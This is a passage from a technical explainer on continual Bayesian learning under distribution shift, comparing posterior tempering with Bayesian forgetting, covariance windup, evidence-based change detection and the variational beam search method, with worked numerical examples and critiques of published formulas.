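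The difference between tempering and Bayesian forgetting is clearest if we write the posterior as the original prior times the likelihood L of all the past data. Tempering p₀ × L gives p₀^β × L^β. Bayesian forgetting gives

p₀^(1−β) × (p₀ × L)^β = p₀ × L^β.

Tempering weakens both the data and the original prior, while Bayesian forgetting weakens only the data. The two methods are equivalent when the original prior is flat.

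The idea is older than Bayesian neural networks. Li and colleagues trace constant-rate tempering to Kulhavý and Zarrop's *On a General Concept of Forgetting* (1993), a paper in a control engineering journal. Signal-processing researchers work with a general version that also covers Bayesian forgetting. They look for the distribution g that minimises

β × KL(g ‖ old posterior) + (1 − β) × KL(g ‖ alternative),

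where the alternative describes what to believe if the old posterior no longer applies. The solution is the old posterior to the power β times the alternative to the power 1 − β. A flat alternative gives tempering, and the original prior gives Bayesian forgetting. In this light β is a degree of trust in the claim that nothing has changed.

Kurle and colleagues brought these ideas to neural networks in 2020, in *Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data*. They proposed both Bayesian forgetting and a Gaussian diffusion process, a model in which the weights move at random. This may be why later papers attribute different formulas to them. Li and colleagues implement the version above, which interpolates between precisions. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary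 environments*, describe an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a constant pull towards a centre. With a rate γ between 0 and 1, it interpolates between variances:

new mean = γμ + (1 − γ)μ₀ and new variance = γ²v + (1 − γ²)v₀.

The two formulas look alike but give very different results. If the old posterior has a weight of 0.25 in each, interpolating precisions gives parameter A a variance of 0.158, while interpolating variances, as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck form does, gives 6.76, nearly a complete restart. Setting γ to 0.993 in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck form brings A's variance down to 0.16 and gives B a variance of 1.11, almost the same as with fixed noise. For a narrow posterior, this form acts like fixed noise with a slight pull toward the prior. A forgetting rate from one paper therefore can't be used unchanged in the other's formula.

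### Directions that the data do not test

New data normally replace the precision that tempering removes, but only for the combinations of parameters they bear on. Lai and Bernstein give the example of a model with three parameters and an input of (1, 1, 0). The measurement depends on the sum of the first two parameters, so it carries no information about their difference or about the third parameter. If similar inputs keep coming, tempering keeps reducing the precision of both, and the new data don't restore it.

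Suppose a parameter has an estimate of 1 and a variance of 0.04, and no further data inform it. The table shows its variance under three rules applied at every step. The value q = 0.0111 matches tempering with β = 0.9 for a parameter that the data inform at each step. The original prior again has mean 0 and variance 9.

| Steps without relevant data | Tempering, β = 0.9 | Fixed noise, q = 0.0111 | Bayesian forgetting, β = 0.9 |
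|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 1,506 | 1.15 | 8.9 |

Under tempering, the variance grows exponentially and soon exceeds that of the original prior, so the model becomes less certain than it was before it saw any data. Adding fixed noise also makes the variance grow without limit, but only linearly.

Control engineers call this *covariance windup*. It causes harm when the model again receives data on the neglected parameter. Suppose that after those 100 steps the parameter's input is 0.01, and noise shifts the measurement by 1, which is one standard deviation. The tempered model changes its estimate by about 13, compared with 0.09 under Bayesian forgetting. *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation* (2025) also cautions that windup greatly reduces the robustness of exponential forgetting to noise.

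Exponential forgetting is safe when the data regularly provide information about every direction, a condition called *persistent excitation*. Lai and Bernstein state that if every step adds a precision of at least α in every direction, the precision never falls below α/(1 − β) or its starting value, whichever is smaller. With α = 1, the first of these values is again the memory length of 1/(1 − β) observations.

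Bayesian forgetting needs no such condition, because the variance approaches the prior's value, 9 in the example, and never exceeds it. At each step without data, the gap between the current precision and the prior's precision shrinks by a factor of β. But the model also loses its estimate, which falls in the example from 1 to 0.54 after 50 steps and to 0.006 after 100. The tempered model still has an estimate of 1, though with almost no confidence in it. Bayesian forgetting is therefore safer if the original prior was sensible, but it works less well if old knowledge about a neglected parameter becomes useful again.

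On the gas-sensor data, Li and colleagues replaced tempering with Bayesian forgetting after an inferred change because it worked better, though they don't explain why. Windup is a plausible reason. The model has 128 input features, and each reading tests only one combination of their coefficients. When Li and colleagues tuned a competing method that applies Bayesian forgetting at every step, the best β for these data was 0.9, a memory of about ten readings. Ten readings can't determine 128 coefficients, so the original prior has to constrain the rest.

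Tempering only after inferred changes slows windup but doesn't prevent it. The image experiments introduced about 33 changes. Tempering with β = 2/3 at each one would multiply a weight's variance by about 650,000 if no data ever constrained that weight. This is the worst case, because any batch that carries information about the weight reduces its variance.

*ARCADE*, the method for robots, also tempers at inferred changes, but it multiplies the precision by β² instead of β, so its β of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 here. The paper proves that repeated tempering does not make the variance of the predictions grow without bound. The proof assumes a limited number of changes and enough data in every direction between them. That is a fair assumption for a robot that moves in varied ways, but it excludes the situation that causes windup.

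Another remedy is to forget only where new data arrive. The algorithm in *SIFt-RLS* splits the precision matrix at each step into a part that the current input provides information about and a remainder, and multiplies only the first part by the forgetting factor. Lai and Bernstein prove that the variance then stays within fixed limits without persistent excitation. However, the model's uncertainty doesn't grow for parameters that recent inputs provided no information about. If one of those parameters has changed in the meantime, the model adapts to it as slowly as an ordinary Bayesian learner would.

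### Tempering the likelihood

The word "tempering" also refers to an operation with nearly the opposite effect. Instead of the old posterior, a modeller can raise the likelihood of the new batch to a power below 1. That makes the new data count for less, so the model adapts more slowly. In the running example, after 25 observations averaging 0 and one new observation of 1, the results are:

| Update | New estimate | New variance |
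|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Old posterior to the power 0.25 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| New likelihood to the power 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Raising the new likelihood to the power 4 would give the same estimate as tempering the posterior with β = 0.25, because the mean depends only on the relative weight of old and new information. But the variance would be 0.034 instead of 0.138. The model would adapt just as far and become more confident, as if it had seen the same observation four times, even though a suspected change should make it less confident.

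Li and colleagues use a second temperature, T, which is separate from β. It divides the evidence the model uses to detect changes and does not directly affect the parameters or their variances. In the image experiments, T is 20,000, roughly the number of observations in a batch. Without it, the evidence from so many images would put the model's probability of a change very close to 0 or 1 each time.

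## How does the model decide that a change has happened?

A model that tempers its posterior only after a change must detect when one has occurred. Li and colleagues give each batch a binary *change variable* sₜ, which equals 1 if the distribution has changed since the previous batch and 0 if it hasn't. Because sₜ is not observed, the model infers it with Bayes' rule, just as it infers its parameters.

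### Two priors for each batch

The model assumes that a batch Dₜ arises in three steps:

1. The change variable sₜ takes the value 1 with a fixed probability, whatever happened earlier (a Bernoulli prior).
2. The parameters θₜ come from a normal distribution centred on the previous posterior mean μ. Its covariance is the previous posterior covariance Σ if sₜ = 0, and the tempered covariance Σ/β if sₜ = 1.
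3. The data come from the likelihood p(Dₜ | θₜ).

The joint probability of all the data, parameters and change variables is the product over time of

p(Dₜ | θₜ) × p(θₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ).

Formally, each batch has its own parameters, which depend on the past only through μ and Σ, but in practice sₜ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and sₜ = 1 adds a tempering step before the same update. The first batch has no earlier posterior to compare with, so the algorithm sets s₁ = 0 and starts testing for changes at the second batch.

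### The evidence ratio

Bayes' rule gives the odds of a change after the batch arrives:

P(sₜ = 1 | Dₜ) / P(sₜ = 0 | Dₜ) = [p(Dₜ | sₜ = 1) / p(Dₜ | sₜ = 0)] × [P(sₜ = 1) / P(sₜ = 0)].

All these probabilities are also conditional on the earlier data and the earlier change decisions, which determine μ and Σ. The first ratio on the right compares the evidence for the batch under the tempered prior with the evidence under the untempered one. The logarithm of the second ratio is the *prior log-odds*, ξ₀. Taking logarithms and converting back to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) gives the probability of a change:

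m = σ( log [p(Dₜ | sₜ = 1) / p(Dₜ | sₜ = 0)] + ξ₀ ).

Duran-Martin and colleagues derive the same formula. The linear-regression appendix in Li and colleagues' paper mistakenly prints a ratio of two logarithms instead of the logarithm of a ratio.

In the running example, with noise variance 1, the posterior after 25 observations has mean 0 and variance 0.04. Tempering with β = 0.25 would raise the variance to 0.16. The prior probability of a change is 0.1, so ξ₀ = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. A new batch of 25 observations then arrives, with an average of 1.

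Only the average matters, because the scatter around it is equally probable under both priors. The average has a noise variance of 1/25, or 0.04. Its total predictive variance is therefore 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 without a change and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 with one. The log evidence ratio is

−½ ln(0.20/0.08) + ½ × 1² × (1/0.08 − 1/0.20) = −0.46 + 3.75 = 3.29.

The negative term arises because the wider prior spreads its probability over more outcomes. The positive term grows with the square of the distance between the batch average and the old estimate. Adding ξ₀ gives log-odds of 1.09, which corresponds to a change probability of 0.75.

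The updated mean is 0.8 if there was a change and 0.5 if there wasn't. The simplest version of the method, greedy search, keeps whichever value of sₜ is more probable, so here it moves the estimate to 0.8.

The table shows how the result depends on the data and on the prior probability of a change:

| Average of the new batch | Log evidence ratio | Change probability, prior 0.01 | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 |
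|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.46 | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.016 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 14.5 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The prior matters a lot for a shift of 1 but hardly at all for a shift of 2. A batch can also raise the odds of a change far more than it can lower them. It can multiply the odds by millions, but even a batch that averages exactly 0 divides them by only 1.6. No batch, however large, can divide them by more than 2, the square root of 1/β.

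The second row also applies to a shift of 1 that arrives halfway through a batch. The model assumes that all the data in a batch share one distribution, so it uses the batch average of 0.5 and assigns a probability of only 0.15 to a change.

### Single observations

Suppose instead that the model receives one observation at a time, and the next one is 3. The predictive variance is 1.04 without a change and 1.16 with one. Because these variances are so close, the log evidence ratio is only 0.39, and the change probability is 0.14. An observation would have to be 6.7 away from the estimate to raise the change probability to 0.5.

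This caution protects the model against moderate outliers, but it also hides real shifts. If 25 observations of exactly 1 arrive one by one and the model decides after each, the change probability stays just under 0.1. The same observations in one batch gave a probability of 0.75. A greedy model can't add up weak evidence from step to step, which is the reason to keep several change histories and delay the decision.

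### Regression and several outputs

In linear regression with noise variance σ², the evidence for a target y at input x is a normal density with mean xᵀμ and variance σ² + xᵀΣx. Tempering changes the variance to σ² + xᵀΣx/β. The test therefore responds to surprising targets rather than surprising inputs. If covariate drift brings unfamiliar inputs but the predictions stay accurate, the evidence counts slightly against a change. That is sensible if the aim is to decide when to relearn, but the change variable can't be relied on to detect drift in general.

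*ARCADE* applies the same test to robots, whose state has several dimensions. One change variable covers all of them, so the log evidence ratio is a sum over dimensions, and any dimension that behaves as expected counts against a change. In the running example, a stream that averages 1 adds 3.29 and each stream that averages 0 subtracts 0.46, so seven unaffected streams would cancel almost all the evidence from one that had shifted.

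### Lower bounds for neural networks

For a neural network, the evidence is as hard to compute exactly as the posterior, so variational inference replaces it with a lower bound. For any distribution q over the weights,

ln p(Dₜ | sₜ) = L(q | sₜ) + KL(q ‖ exact posterior given sₜ),

where L is the VCL objective (the average fit to the batch minus the KL penalty), with the tempered prior in place of the old posterior when sₜ = 1. A KL divergence is never negative, so L can't exceed the log evidence, hence its name, the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Because the two cases have different priors, the network has to train on each batch twice, once from each prior. Call the two highest bounds L₁ (change) and L₀ (no change).

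The change variable needs an approximate distribution too. If m is the probability it gives to sₜ = 1, the bound for the weights and the change variable together is

m × [ln P(sₜ = 1) + L₁ − ln m] + (1 − m) × [ln P(sₜ = 0) + L₀ − ln(1 − m)].

L₁ and L₀ don't depend on m, so the two training runs can come first. Differentiating with respect to m and setting the result to zero gives

ln(m/(1 − m)) = L₁ − L₀ + ξ₀, or m = σ(L₁ − L₀ + ξ₀).

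The second derivative, −1/m − 1/(1 − m), is always negative, so this is the maximum. The formula is the exact one with lower bounds in place of the two log evidences, and once both networks are trained, the test is just a subtraction.

### The error from comparing two bounds

Li and colleagues note in their workshop paper that the change probability is more precise when the bounds are tighter. More exactly, the error depends on the difference between the two bounds' gaps from the log evidence. If both bounds fall short by 50, the errors cancel, but if one falls short by 50 and the other by 53, the odds are wrong by a factor of about 20.

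The gaps may well be unequal. The approximation treats the weights as independent, so it misses correlations between them. New data create these correlations, and a confident prior suppresses them more than a tempered one does.

Suppose, for example, that a regression has two coefficients, each with a prior variance of 0.04 and no prior correlation. A batch of 25 observations arrives, with inputs that have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9. The posterior correlation between the coefficients then has a magnitude of 0.45 without tempering and 0.72 with β = 0.25. For a correlation ρ, the gap is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.11 without tempering and 0.37 with it. The bounds therefore understate the odds of a change by a factor of about 1.3. With ten such pairs of coefficients, the errors would all be in the same direction, and the bounds would understate the odds by a factor of 12.

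Other errors come from the computation. Li and colleagues estimated each bound by averaging 10,000 random draws of the weights, which leaves some noise. The two training runs may also stop at different distances from their optimum, and stopping early lowers that run's bound.

Nobody has measured how much these errors matter in the image experiments. The workshop paper reports that the greedy version detected only a small fraction of the image shifts. Bounds biased against a change could contribute to that, as could the penalty from the wider prior, which applies to every weight. With β = 2/3, a weight that the batch determines well but that hasn't moved can subtract up to ½ ln(1.5), or 0.20, from the log evidence ratio. In a network with 100,000 weights, these reductions could total about 20,000.

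### Dividing the evidence by 20,000

Without the temperature T, an average advantage of 0.01 per image would add up to 200 over 20,000 images, which means odds of e²⁰⁰ to 1, even if the advantage came from an error in the bounds. Almost all the weight would then go to one change history, and the others would have no influence on the predictions. Li and colleagues therefore divided the bounds by the number of observations:

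m = σ( (L₁ − L₀)/T + ξ₀ ), with T = 20,000.

A batch held about 16,700 images for one dataset (CIFAR-10) and 24,400 for the other (SVHN), so 20,000 is a round figure for both.

After the division, m depends on the average advantage per image. The difference of 200 becomes 0.01, and m is 0.5025. To bring m to 0.73, the tempered prior would need an average advantage of 1 per image, which is very large for a ten-class classifier, since random guessing gives a loss of only ln 10, or 2.3, per image. So m stays close to 0.5 in almost any realistic case and no longer measures how probable a change is. In the running example, setting T to the batch size of 25 lowers the change probability from 0.75 to 0.11 on the same data. The workshop paper acknowledges that the tempered version no longer follows the strict Bayesian paradigm.

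Dividing by the temperature T does not affect the decisions of a greedy model in the image experiments. Li and colleagues set ξ₀ to 0 there, so m is above 0.5 whenever L₁ exceeds L₀, and the model would make the same decisions with T = 1. The temperature matters only when the model compares several histories, because it keeps the weight from concentrating on one of them.

If ξ₀ isn't 0, T also changes the decisions. The model then assigns a higher probability to a change than to no change only if L₁ − L₀ exceeds −T × ξ₀. With a prior change probability of 0.1, this threshold is about 44,000 when T = 20,000, compared with 2.2 when T = 1. At the higher T, a prior of 10% would rule out nearly all changes, so choosing ξ₀ to reflect how often changes happen requires taking T into account.

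For their models of how word meanings change, Li and colleagues left T at 1 and made ξ₀ strongly negative instead. Their main settings were −10 for two collections of texts and −1 for the third. They also tried values from −4 down to −1,000,000 to see how few changes a model could work with. The lowest value works as a threshold for how much evidence is required before the model changes a word's representation. Read literally, it is a prior probability of e^(−1,000,000), which is too small to be a realistic belief about language.

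### How unknown are the rate and the strength?

Li and colleagues' method assumes something about how often shifts occur, because the user chooses ξ₀, which sets a fixed, independent probability of a change at each step. A prior probability of 0.1, for example, implies a change every ten batches on average. Li and colleagues nevertheless present the method as one for shifts of unknown rate and intensity, and say that it "makes no assumption about its frequency". Duran-Martin and colleagues make the assumption clear by using the same symbol, κ, for this probability and for the constant hazard rate in BOCD. *ARCADE* also lists the prior change probability and β as user inputs.

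For the word models, Li and colleagues first adjusted β until the jumps were the size they wanted, then adjusted ξ₀ to get the change frequency they wanted. This is a reasonable way to produce a readable history of a word, but because they tuned the frequency, the number of changes can't count as a discovery about the language.

The claim is easier to defend as a comparison with constant forgetting. A model that tempers at every step forgets at the chosen rate whatever the data are. Here the assumed frequency of changes only shifts the threshold for detecting one, and strong evidence overrides it, as with the shift of 2 in the table. The user doesn't have to know when changes will happen, and a poor guess about how often they happen mainly affects borderline cases.

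The strength of a shift is also not entirely fixed in advance, because repeated detections can add up. Suppose the mean in the running example jumps by 5 instead of 1, and the batches that follow all average 5. The first batch gives a change probability close to 1 and moves the estimate to 4. The second lies 1 away from the new estimate, which gives a change probability of 0.79, so a greedy model tempers again and moves the estimate to 4.76. The third gives a probability below 0.1, so the model stops tempering. The original 25 observations have now been tempered twice and have the weight of about 1.6 observations, the same as if they had been tempered once with a β of 0.0625.

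Gradual drift can trigger a detection in a similar way, but only after the model's estimate has fallen well behind the data. If the batch averages rise by 0.3 each time (0.3, 0.6, 0.9, ...), the greedy model detects no change in the first four batches. At the fifth, its estimate of 0.6 trails the batch average by 0.9, the change probability reaches 0.60, and tempering raises the estimate to 1.0.

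Several detections can combine into stronger forgetting, but a single detection can't cause less forgetting than β sets. β also affects the test itself, because it defines the alternative that the model compares with "no change". For the batch that averages 1, the log evidence ratio rises from 0.30 at β = 0.9 to 3.29 at β = 0.25 and peaks at 4.49 near β = 0.04. It then falls to 3.13 at β = 0.001, because a very wide prior spreads its probability too thinly. The best β for detecting a shift therefore depends on the size of the shift, which the user doesn't know.

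### Why a larger β gave more detections

Li and colleagues varied β on the basketball player's path, using greedy search and holding the other settings fixed. The model detected more change points with a larger β. They take this as confirmation that β controls the assumed strength of shifts, so a model with a larger β responds to smaller ones. The result is surprising at first, because a β close to 1 makes the tempered prior almost the same as the untempered one, and one might expect that to make a change harder to recognise.

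The prior change probability matters at least as much. Li and colleagues set it to 0.507 for these plots, which makes ξ₀ equal to 0.028. As β approaches 1, the two priors coincide, so the log evidence ratio approaches 0 for any data and m approaches the prior change probability of 0.507. Because this is above one half, the greedy rule declares a change even when the data favour neither hypothesis.

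The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the observations arrive one at a time, with the same prior probability of 0.507. The strongest possible evidence against a change is an observation exactly equal to the estimate. If even that can't outweigh 0.028, the model declares a change whatever it observes. This happens once the posterior has more than a certain weight:

| β | Weight of the posterior above which every observation counts as a change |
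|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1 observation |
| 0.5 | about 16 observations |
| 0.25 | about 51 observations |

With β = 0.9, the model tempers at every step, because the weight under constant tempering settles at 10, far above 1. The change variable then has no function, and the method is equivalent to exponential forgetting. With β = 0.5, a posterior with the weight of 17 observations drops to 9.5 after one tempering and one update. The model then counts the next observation as a change only if it lies at least 0.67 from the estimate, which happens about half the time even on a stable stream.

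With a prior probability below one half, the effect of β can reverse, so that a larger β gives fewer detections. As β approaches 1, m approaches the prior probability, and the greedy rule never declares a change. For the batch that averages 1, with a prior of 0.1, the change probability is 0.75 with β = 0.25, 0.42 with β = 0.5 and 0.13 with β = 0.9. The basketball result therefore shows the effect of β only for a prior that slightly favours change. When Li and colleagues tuned the method on the basketball and gas-sensor data, they tried only prior probabilities above 0.5.

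## How does it keep several change histories in play?

In the running example, a greedy model never tempers when 25 observations of 1 arrive one at a time, because no single observation is strong enough evidence of a change.

The evidence does accumulate if the model keeps two posteriors, one assuming no change and the other assuming a change at the first new observation and none afterwards. The table compares how well they explain all the new observations together, again with β = 0.25 and a prior change probability of 0.1.

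| New observations of 1 | Log evidence ratio | Odds of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 | 1 to 9 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1 to 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1 to 2.4 |
| 16 | 2.24 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 25 | 3.29 | 3 to 1 |

The change becomes the better explanation at the 16th observation. After 25 observations, the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of a change, the same as when all 25 arrive in one batch.

This comparison assumes a known time to test, but in practice a change could have happened at any batch, or at several. A *change history* is one complete sequence of values s₁ to sₜ, and each new batch doubles the number of possible histories. With s₁ fixed at 0, there are 2ᵗ⁻¹ histories after t batches. The 100 batches of the image experiments give about 10³⁰ histories, each with its own posterior over the network's weights.

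A model that tempers can't reduce these histories to run lengths, because its posterior depends on every earlier change. Li and colleagues therefore keep only a fixed number K of histories. Their method, *variational beam search* (VBS), is named after beam search, which extends a limited set of partial solutions step by step and drops the weakest.

### From K histories to 2K and back

For each batch, VBS goes through five steps:

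1. It copies each of the K histories and appends sₜ = 0 to one copy and sₜ = 1 to the other.
2. It uses the old posterior as the prior for the first copy and the tempered posterior for the second.
3. It updates all 2K priors on the new batch. For a neural network, this means 2K separate training runs.
4. It computes the change probability m within each original history, and from that a weight for each of the 2K extended ones.
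5. It keeps K of them, discards the rest and rescales the remaining weights to total 1.

The search starts from a single history, so a beam of six isn't full until the fourth batch, when the search keeps six of eight candidates. With K = 1, the method is greedy search.

A small beam can be enough. Suppose every old observation in the running example is 0 and every new one is 1. With K = 2 and weights that follow Bayes' rule, the history with a change at the first new observation enters the beam at once and stays there until it has the largest weight. It always outranks histories that put the change later, because those use the old posterior to predict some of the 1s. Real data are noisier, and if the first few observations after a shift lie near 0, the correct history may drop out of the beam, and the method can't restore it.

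### Near-copies in the beam

The beam tends to fill up with histories that differ only in their last few entries. If one history scores far above the rest, both of its extensions outrank every other candidate, then so do the extensions of those two, and soon every history in the beam descends from it. Li and colleagues found that plain beam search "does not realize its full potential" for this reason, so they changed the pruning step.

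Two candidates belong to the same *family* if they differ only in the latest value sₜ. The modified rule first drops the lowest-weighted third of the 2K candidates, which leaves 4K/3. It then keeps the K with the largest weights, while including at least one member of every remaining family.

For example, let K = 3, with original histories A, B and C:

| Candidate | Weight | Plain pruning | Modified rule |
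|---|---|---|---|
| A, no change | 0.35 | keeps | keeps |
| A, change | 0.22 | keeps | drops |
| B, no change | 0.18 | keeps | keeps |
| C, no change | 0.12 | drops | keeps |
| B, change | 0.08 | drops | drops |
| C, change | 0.05 | drops | drops |

Here the rule keeps family C and drops a candidate with nearly twice its weight. The dropped candidate extends the leading history with a change that has just happened, so keeping older alternatives can make the model discard a new one.

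The rule looks back only one step, which limits how much diversity it can protect. Suppose six histories have clearly different weights and the next few batches give no reason to prefer either value of sₜ, so every history splits its weight evenly. After three batches, descendants of the leading history fill all six places under both plain pruning and the modified rule. This is an extreme case, and Li and colleagues report that the rule worked robustly across their experiments.

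The rule also requires K, the number of candidates, to be a multiple of 3. The main experiments used 3 and 6, but the toy example used 2, and the word embeddings that accompany the released code (mandt-lab's *variational-beam-search*) used 8. A third of 2 or 8 isn't a whole number, so the rule would need some form of rounding for those sizes.

### The weight of a history

Pruning is only as good as the weights. The correct ones follow from Bayes' rule. Let h be a history up to the previous batch, with weight wₜ₋₁(h). The weight of its extension by sₜ is

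wₜ(h, sₜ) ∝ wₜ₋₁(h) × P(sₜ) × p(Dₜ | h, sₜ).

The last factor is the evidence for the new batch under the prior that this extension uses. Averaging the evidence over the two values of sₜ gives the evidence for the original history as a whole:

p(Dₜ | h) = P(sₜ = 0) × p(Dₜ | h, sₜ = 0) + P(sₜ = 1) × p(Dₜ | h, sₜ = 1).

The posterior probability of sₜ within that history is P(sₜ) × p(Dₜ | h, sₜ) divided by this average. It equals m for a change and 1 − m for no change. Substituting it into the first formula gives

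wₜ(h, sₜ) ∝ wₜ₋₁(h) × p(Dₜ | h) × P(sₜ | h, Dₜ).

A history's new weight has three factors: its old weight, how well it predicted the batch, and the result of the change test within it. The odds in this section's first table follow this rule.

### The missing factor

Li and colleagues begin with an expression equivalent to the first formula. In the next line they reduce it to

wₜ(h, sₜ) ∝ wₜ₋₁(h) × P(sₜ | h, Dₜ),

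which omits p(Dₜ | h). Dropping a factor is harmless when it is the same for every candidate, but this one differs from history to history. The pseudocode in their published supplement uses the shortened rule too.

Since m and 1 − m add up to 1, the two extensions of a history under this rule have weights that add up to its old weight, however badly it predicted the batch. Suppose histories A and B have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the new batch has evidence 0.01 under A and 0.2 under B. For simplicity, assume the batch is uninformative about a change within each history, so m stays at its prior value of 0.1.

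| Candidate | Weight with the evidence factor | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|
| A, no change | 0.063 | 0.54 |
| A, change | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| B, no change | 0.837 | 0.36 |
| B, change | 0.093 | 0.04 |

B gave the batch 20 times the probability that A did. The full rule raises B's total weight from 0.4 to 0.93, while the shortened rule leaves it at 0.4.

The shortened rule also loses most of the benefit of waiting. In the running example, 25 single observations of 1 should bring the odds of a change to 3 to 1. Under the shortened rule, the history with the change starts at odds of about 1 to 9 and reaches only about 1 to 8 after all 25. Its better predictions barely change the odds, because the change test within each history stays close to the prior.

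The ranking of histories can still change under this rule. The rule splits a history's weight evenly between two extensions when its test is undecided, but gives nearly all of it to one extension when the test is decisive. It therefore favours histories with clear-cut tests over those with accurate predictions.

It is unclear which rule produced the published results. Duran-Martin and colleagues include the evidence factor in their general formula for such weights, but their appendix on VBS repeats the shortened version. The mandt-lab README lists the commands for each experiment but doesn't describe how the program calculates the weights. The results don't show which rule was used either, since the two rules can produce many of the same patterns.

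How much it matters depends on the experiment. Greedy search is unaffected because it has only one history to extend. The image experiments are probably not very sensitive to it, because dividing the evidence by T = 20,000 would also shrink this factor. If two histories' evidence bounds differ by 200, the factor changes their relative weights by only 1%. It matters most when the model receives one observation at a time at T = 1, because each test is then weak and most of the information comes from how well the histories predict over many steps.

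The scoring rule in *ARCADE* appears to have the opposite fault, counting the evidence twice when it compares two extensions of the same history. For each extension, it adds both the log evidence for the new observation and the log posterior probability of the change variable, which already contains that evidence. It should use the log prior probability instead of the log posterior. With a log evidence ratio of 3.29 and a prior of 0.1, the change probability should be 0.75, but this score gives 0.99. The error is smaller between different histories because the posterior also divides by the history's average evidence, which cancels most of the repetition.

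### Correction in hindsight

When a less probable change history becomes the most probable one, the model in effect revises its earlier decisions about when the distribution shifted. It can't improve the predictions it has already made, but its current estimate now comes from a posterior that was tempered at the right time. The model can make this switch without reprocessing old data.

Li and colleagues demonstrate this with 30 simulated points whose mean takes two steps of size 1 at random times, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The prior change probability was 0.1 and K was 2. When the method detected a change, it added fixed noise of variance 1 instead of tempering. At first the leading history contained one shift. At step 23, a history with two shifts overtook it, matching how the data were generated. In the workshop paper, a beam of size 1 failed to recognise the double jump.

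Greedy search has trouble here because of the settings. Suppose ten observations average 0 and the next ones are exactly 1. The first of these gives a change probability of 0.18, the second 0.15 and the third 0.12, because each one moves the no-change estimate a little closer to 1 and makes the next less surprising. Under the full weight rule, a history that placed a change at the first of these observations would become more probable than the no-change history at the third. The demonstration uses a single simulated sequence, so it shows that a late correction can happen, but not how often.

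For this example and the word models, Li and colleagues also used a "shy" variant that delays the output. It reports the estimate from just before each detected change, which draws on all the data since the previous change. This makes a plot of the past easier to read, but it doesn't help with immediate predictions.

The researchers tested the effect of beam size, K, on one basketball player's trajectory from a November 2015 game between the Los Angeles Clippers and the Dallas Mavericks. They again set the prior change probability to 0.507 for every beam size. With K = 1, the detected changes fell where the player changed direction. With K = 3 or 6, some also seemed to fall where his speed changed. The average log-likelihood of the predictions improved as K grew.

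This is modest evidence for a larger beam. Nobody labelled the true change points, so the extra ones could be real shifts or false alarms. The average scores for K = 1, 3 and 6 are also nearly the same over ten test trajectories, with settings tuned for each beam size. The image experiments give a better reason to keep several histories. Li and colleagues report that larger beams found several shifts in those experiments, while greedy search missed most of them.

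### Binary histories and run lengths

Unlike a run length, which records only the latest change, a binary history records every change. This matters when part of the old posterior is kept after a change. For example, the 25 observations that average 0 could be followed by two observations of 1. One history has a change at each of the two new observations, and another has a change only at the second. The latest change comes at the same time in both, so BOCD treats them as one hypothesis with one posterior. With β = 0.25, VBS estimates 0.44 under the first history and 0.17 under the second, because the first weakens the old data twice.

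There are far more possible change histories than run lengths. After 100 batches, there are about 10³⁰ binary histories but only about 100 run lengths, and a beam of six keeps six of either. BOCD also adds up the probability of every earlier history that leads to the same run length, whereas each weight in VBS belongs to one exact sequence. If the timing of a change is uncertain, its probability can be split among several sequences. Suppose the unchanged history has a weight of 0.3, and histories with a change at steps 26, 27 and 28 have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. The history with the highest weight contains no change, although the probability of a change is 0.7.

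The two methods also differ in the amount of computation they need. With K hypotheses, VBS performs 2K updates on each batch, while BOCD performs K + 1 because it extends each run length and adds a new one. In the README's commands, running all hypotheses in parallel therefore takes six graphics processors (GPUs) for VBS with K = 3 and seven for BOCD with K = 6.

Li and colleagues argue that binary histories are easier to read because a user can take the detected changes directly from the values of s₁ to sₜ. When BOCD recognises a change, the most probable run length is often already above 1, so the user needs another rule to turn run lengths into change points. For the basketball data, they set a threshold of 50 by hand. The list of changes from VBS also depends on settings the user picks, in particular the prior change probability and β, although they describe VBS as free of such subjective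 choices.

### One history or an average of all

The model can predict using only the history with the largest weight, or it can average the predictions of all K histories in proportion to their weights. Averaging is the standard Bayesian approach, and both Duran-Martin and colleagues' framework and *ARCADE* prescribe it.

Consider the running example with only two histories, one with no change and one with a change at the first new observation. The leading history switches at the 16th observation of 1, and its estimate jumps from 0.38 to 0.72. The average over both histories rises only from 0.53 to 0.56 at that step. It starts moving towards the new mean earlier, and after 10 observations it is at 0.38, while the leading history's estimate is still 0.29. Once the correct history leads, the average lags behind it. After 25 observations, the average is 0.73 and the leading history's estimate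 is 0.80.

Averaging also captures the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between histories. At the 16th observation, the two posteriors have variances of 0.024 and 0.045, and the difference between their means adds a further 0.027. *ARCADE* includes this term in the uncertainty it passes to the robot's controller, so that the controller can be more cautious while the histories disagree.

In their supervised experiments, Li and colleagues report only the dominant history, for both BOCD and VBS. This is odd because their reason for introducing the temperature T was that the other histories would otherwise have no effect on predictions. If only the dominant history makes predictions, T can affect them only by changing which histories survive and which one is dominant.

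The earlier workshop paper labels its VBS results "ensemble", which suggests that it averaged. Its image accuracies are 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher than the later paper's for K = 3 and 6, and identical for K = 1. This would fit a slight benefit from averaging, but the reported standard deviations are at least as large as the gaps, and other details may have changed between the papers.

### The cost of a larger beam

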